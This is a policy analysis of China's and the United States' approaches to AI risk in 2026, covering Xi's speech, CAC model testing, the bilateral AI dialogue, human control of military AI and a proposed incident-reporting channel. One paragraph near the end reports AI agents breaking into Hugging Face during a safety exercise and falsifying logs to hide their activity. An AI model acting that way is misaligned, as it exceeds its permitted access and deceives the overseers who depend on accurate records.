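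Schaefer expected the speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. That would be a major change, because the CAC's published tests check a model's output. Little in the following months supported her forecast. October's draft export limits did not require a capability test before a release in China. In December, China still had no comprehensive AI law, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

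Gilad Abiri, who co-wrote *A Red Flag?*, argued in Caixin in late November that China and the United States should next hold talks on what developers must do before they release a system. Officials may have added questions about capability to the CAC's tests, but outsiders could not tell because the tests are unpublished.

Some influential Chinese researchers also worry about controlling AI systems but oppose a general slowdown. Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that restrictions should target systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. But Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If so, a regulator could not restrict only the dangerous systems, and would have to choose between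 slowing many projects and accepting the risk.

This concern doesn't seem to come from censorship. Xi and Gao are worried about systems that misbehave, as are many people in countries with no content controls. Xi's speech is good evidence that the leadership takes the risk seriously enough to name it in public, but weak evidence that it would accept a damaging delay to reduce it.

### If the United States races, slows down or offers to share

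A government that puts control first and one that wants both control and speed should respond differently to American policy.

| If the United States | Control first | Wants both |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Keeps its controls even where they slow its best laboratories | Keeps cheap censorship, drops costly controls, spends more on chips and research |
| Slows down | Slows down too, or uses the relief to tighten control | Keeps going, unless it fears the technology and can check that the Americans have slowed |
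| Leads and offers to share | Refuses anything it cannot censor | Takes what it can, filters the output and keeps building its own |

The two predictions differ most if the United States races, and China's record after ChatGPT fits the "wants both" column better. The pressure to race would probably be greatest in the armed forces, which the rules for public chatbots don't cover. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A military that worries about being too slow has a strong reason to take people out of its decision-making.

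China has already seen a small American slowdown. After Amodei's essay in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Musk backed his call. Amodei and Altman later said that their companies had slowed internal development, which Altman described as a real competitive disadvantage. A government that put control first might have welcomed the slowdown, because it could have tightened its own controls without falling further behind.

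China's foreign ministry called Amodei's warning fearmongering. *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), an investigation by the state newspaper Global Times, accused the executives of trying to maintain their market dominance. At the Hong Kong forum, Gao said "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of AI.

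These responses fit a government that wants both, but they are a poor test of what China would do if the United States slowed down. Amodei had combined his appeal with a demand for continued chip restrictions, so the proposal looked from Beijing like a plan to keep China behind, as the experts Qi quotes complained. The US government hadn't agreed to a slowdown that China could match, and China had no way to verify one. Global Times pointed out that the same companies were still expanding their computing power and preparing new models. Gao and Gong are also advisers and researchers whose views may differ from the leadership's.

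The United States has not made a serious offer to share its lead, and Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to. China Daily, a state newspaper, complained in a November editorial that Washington promotes cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. The closest the United States has come to an offer is licensing the sale of H200 chips, and China bought few of them.

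A refusal would reveal little about Beijing's priorities anyway. Amodei's version of sharing would require China to support a strategy to promote democracy, which the party would reject whether it put political control ahead of reaching the frontier or wanted both. Even without that condition, China might refuse because American companies could cut off access whenever Washington told them to. China's response to an offer of methods for testing and controlling models would reveal more, because it could use them without depending on an American service. If Chinese leaders feared losing control of AI, they would have good reason to make their laboratories adopt the methods.

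### The US–China dialogue as a partial test

The two governments have begun to discuss something like this. Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said at the time that one aim was to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors.

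Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of wider trade talks. Combining the two may have made progress harder. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested keeping disputes such as chip exports in separate meetings to create a better atmosphere.

After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are very similar. In them, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither promises to limit training or release.

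In a speech on 10 November, Bessent went a little further and said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also said the countries would keep competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

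Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should make sure AI stays under human control.

The military understanding could matter a great deal because it would limit how each country uses AI even when speed is an advantage. But neither government included it in a written statement, and Bessent said it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed.

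United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had set the dialogue's next session for 27 November. In December, the Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, still described the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

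So far the dialogue gives little reason to favor either view of Beijing's priorities. A government that put control first would have agreed to talk, and so would one that wanted both, because talking requires giving up almost nothing. The dialogue does count against the idea that Beijing has no interest in the risk of losing control of AI, though China may also value the talks as a way to help its trade relations and its image as a responsible power.

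A working incident channel would require more from both sides. It might cover accidents like the recent one VOA describes, in which nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If a Chinese laboratory had a similar accident during internal testing, the Interim Measures would not normally apply.

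Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the two governments would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Gong has called for mandatory reporting in China and for a shared definition of an AI accident. If Beijing required its laboratories to report failures that occurred in internal testing, and then told Washington about the serious ones, it would be giving up real secrecy and prestige to control AI.
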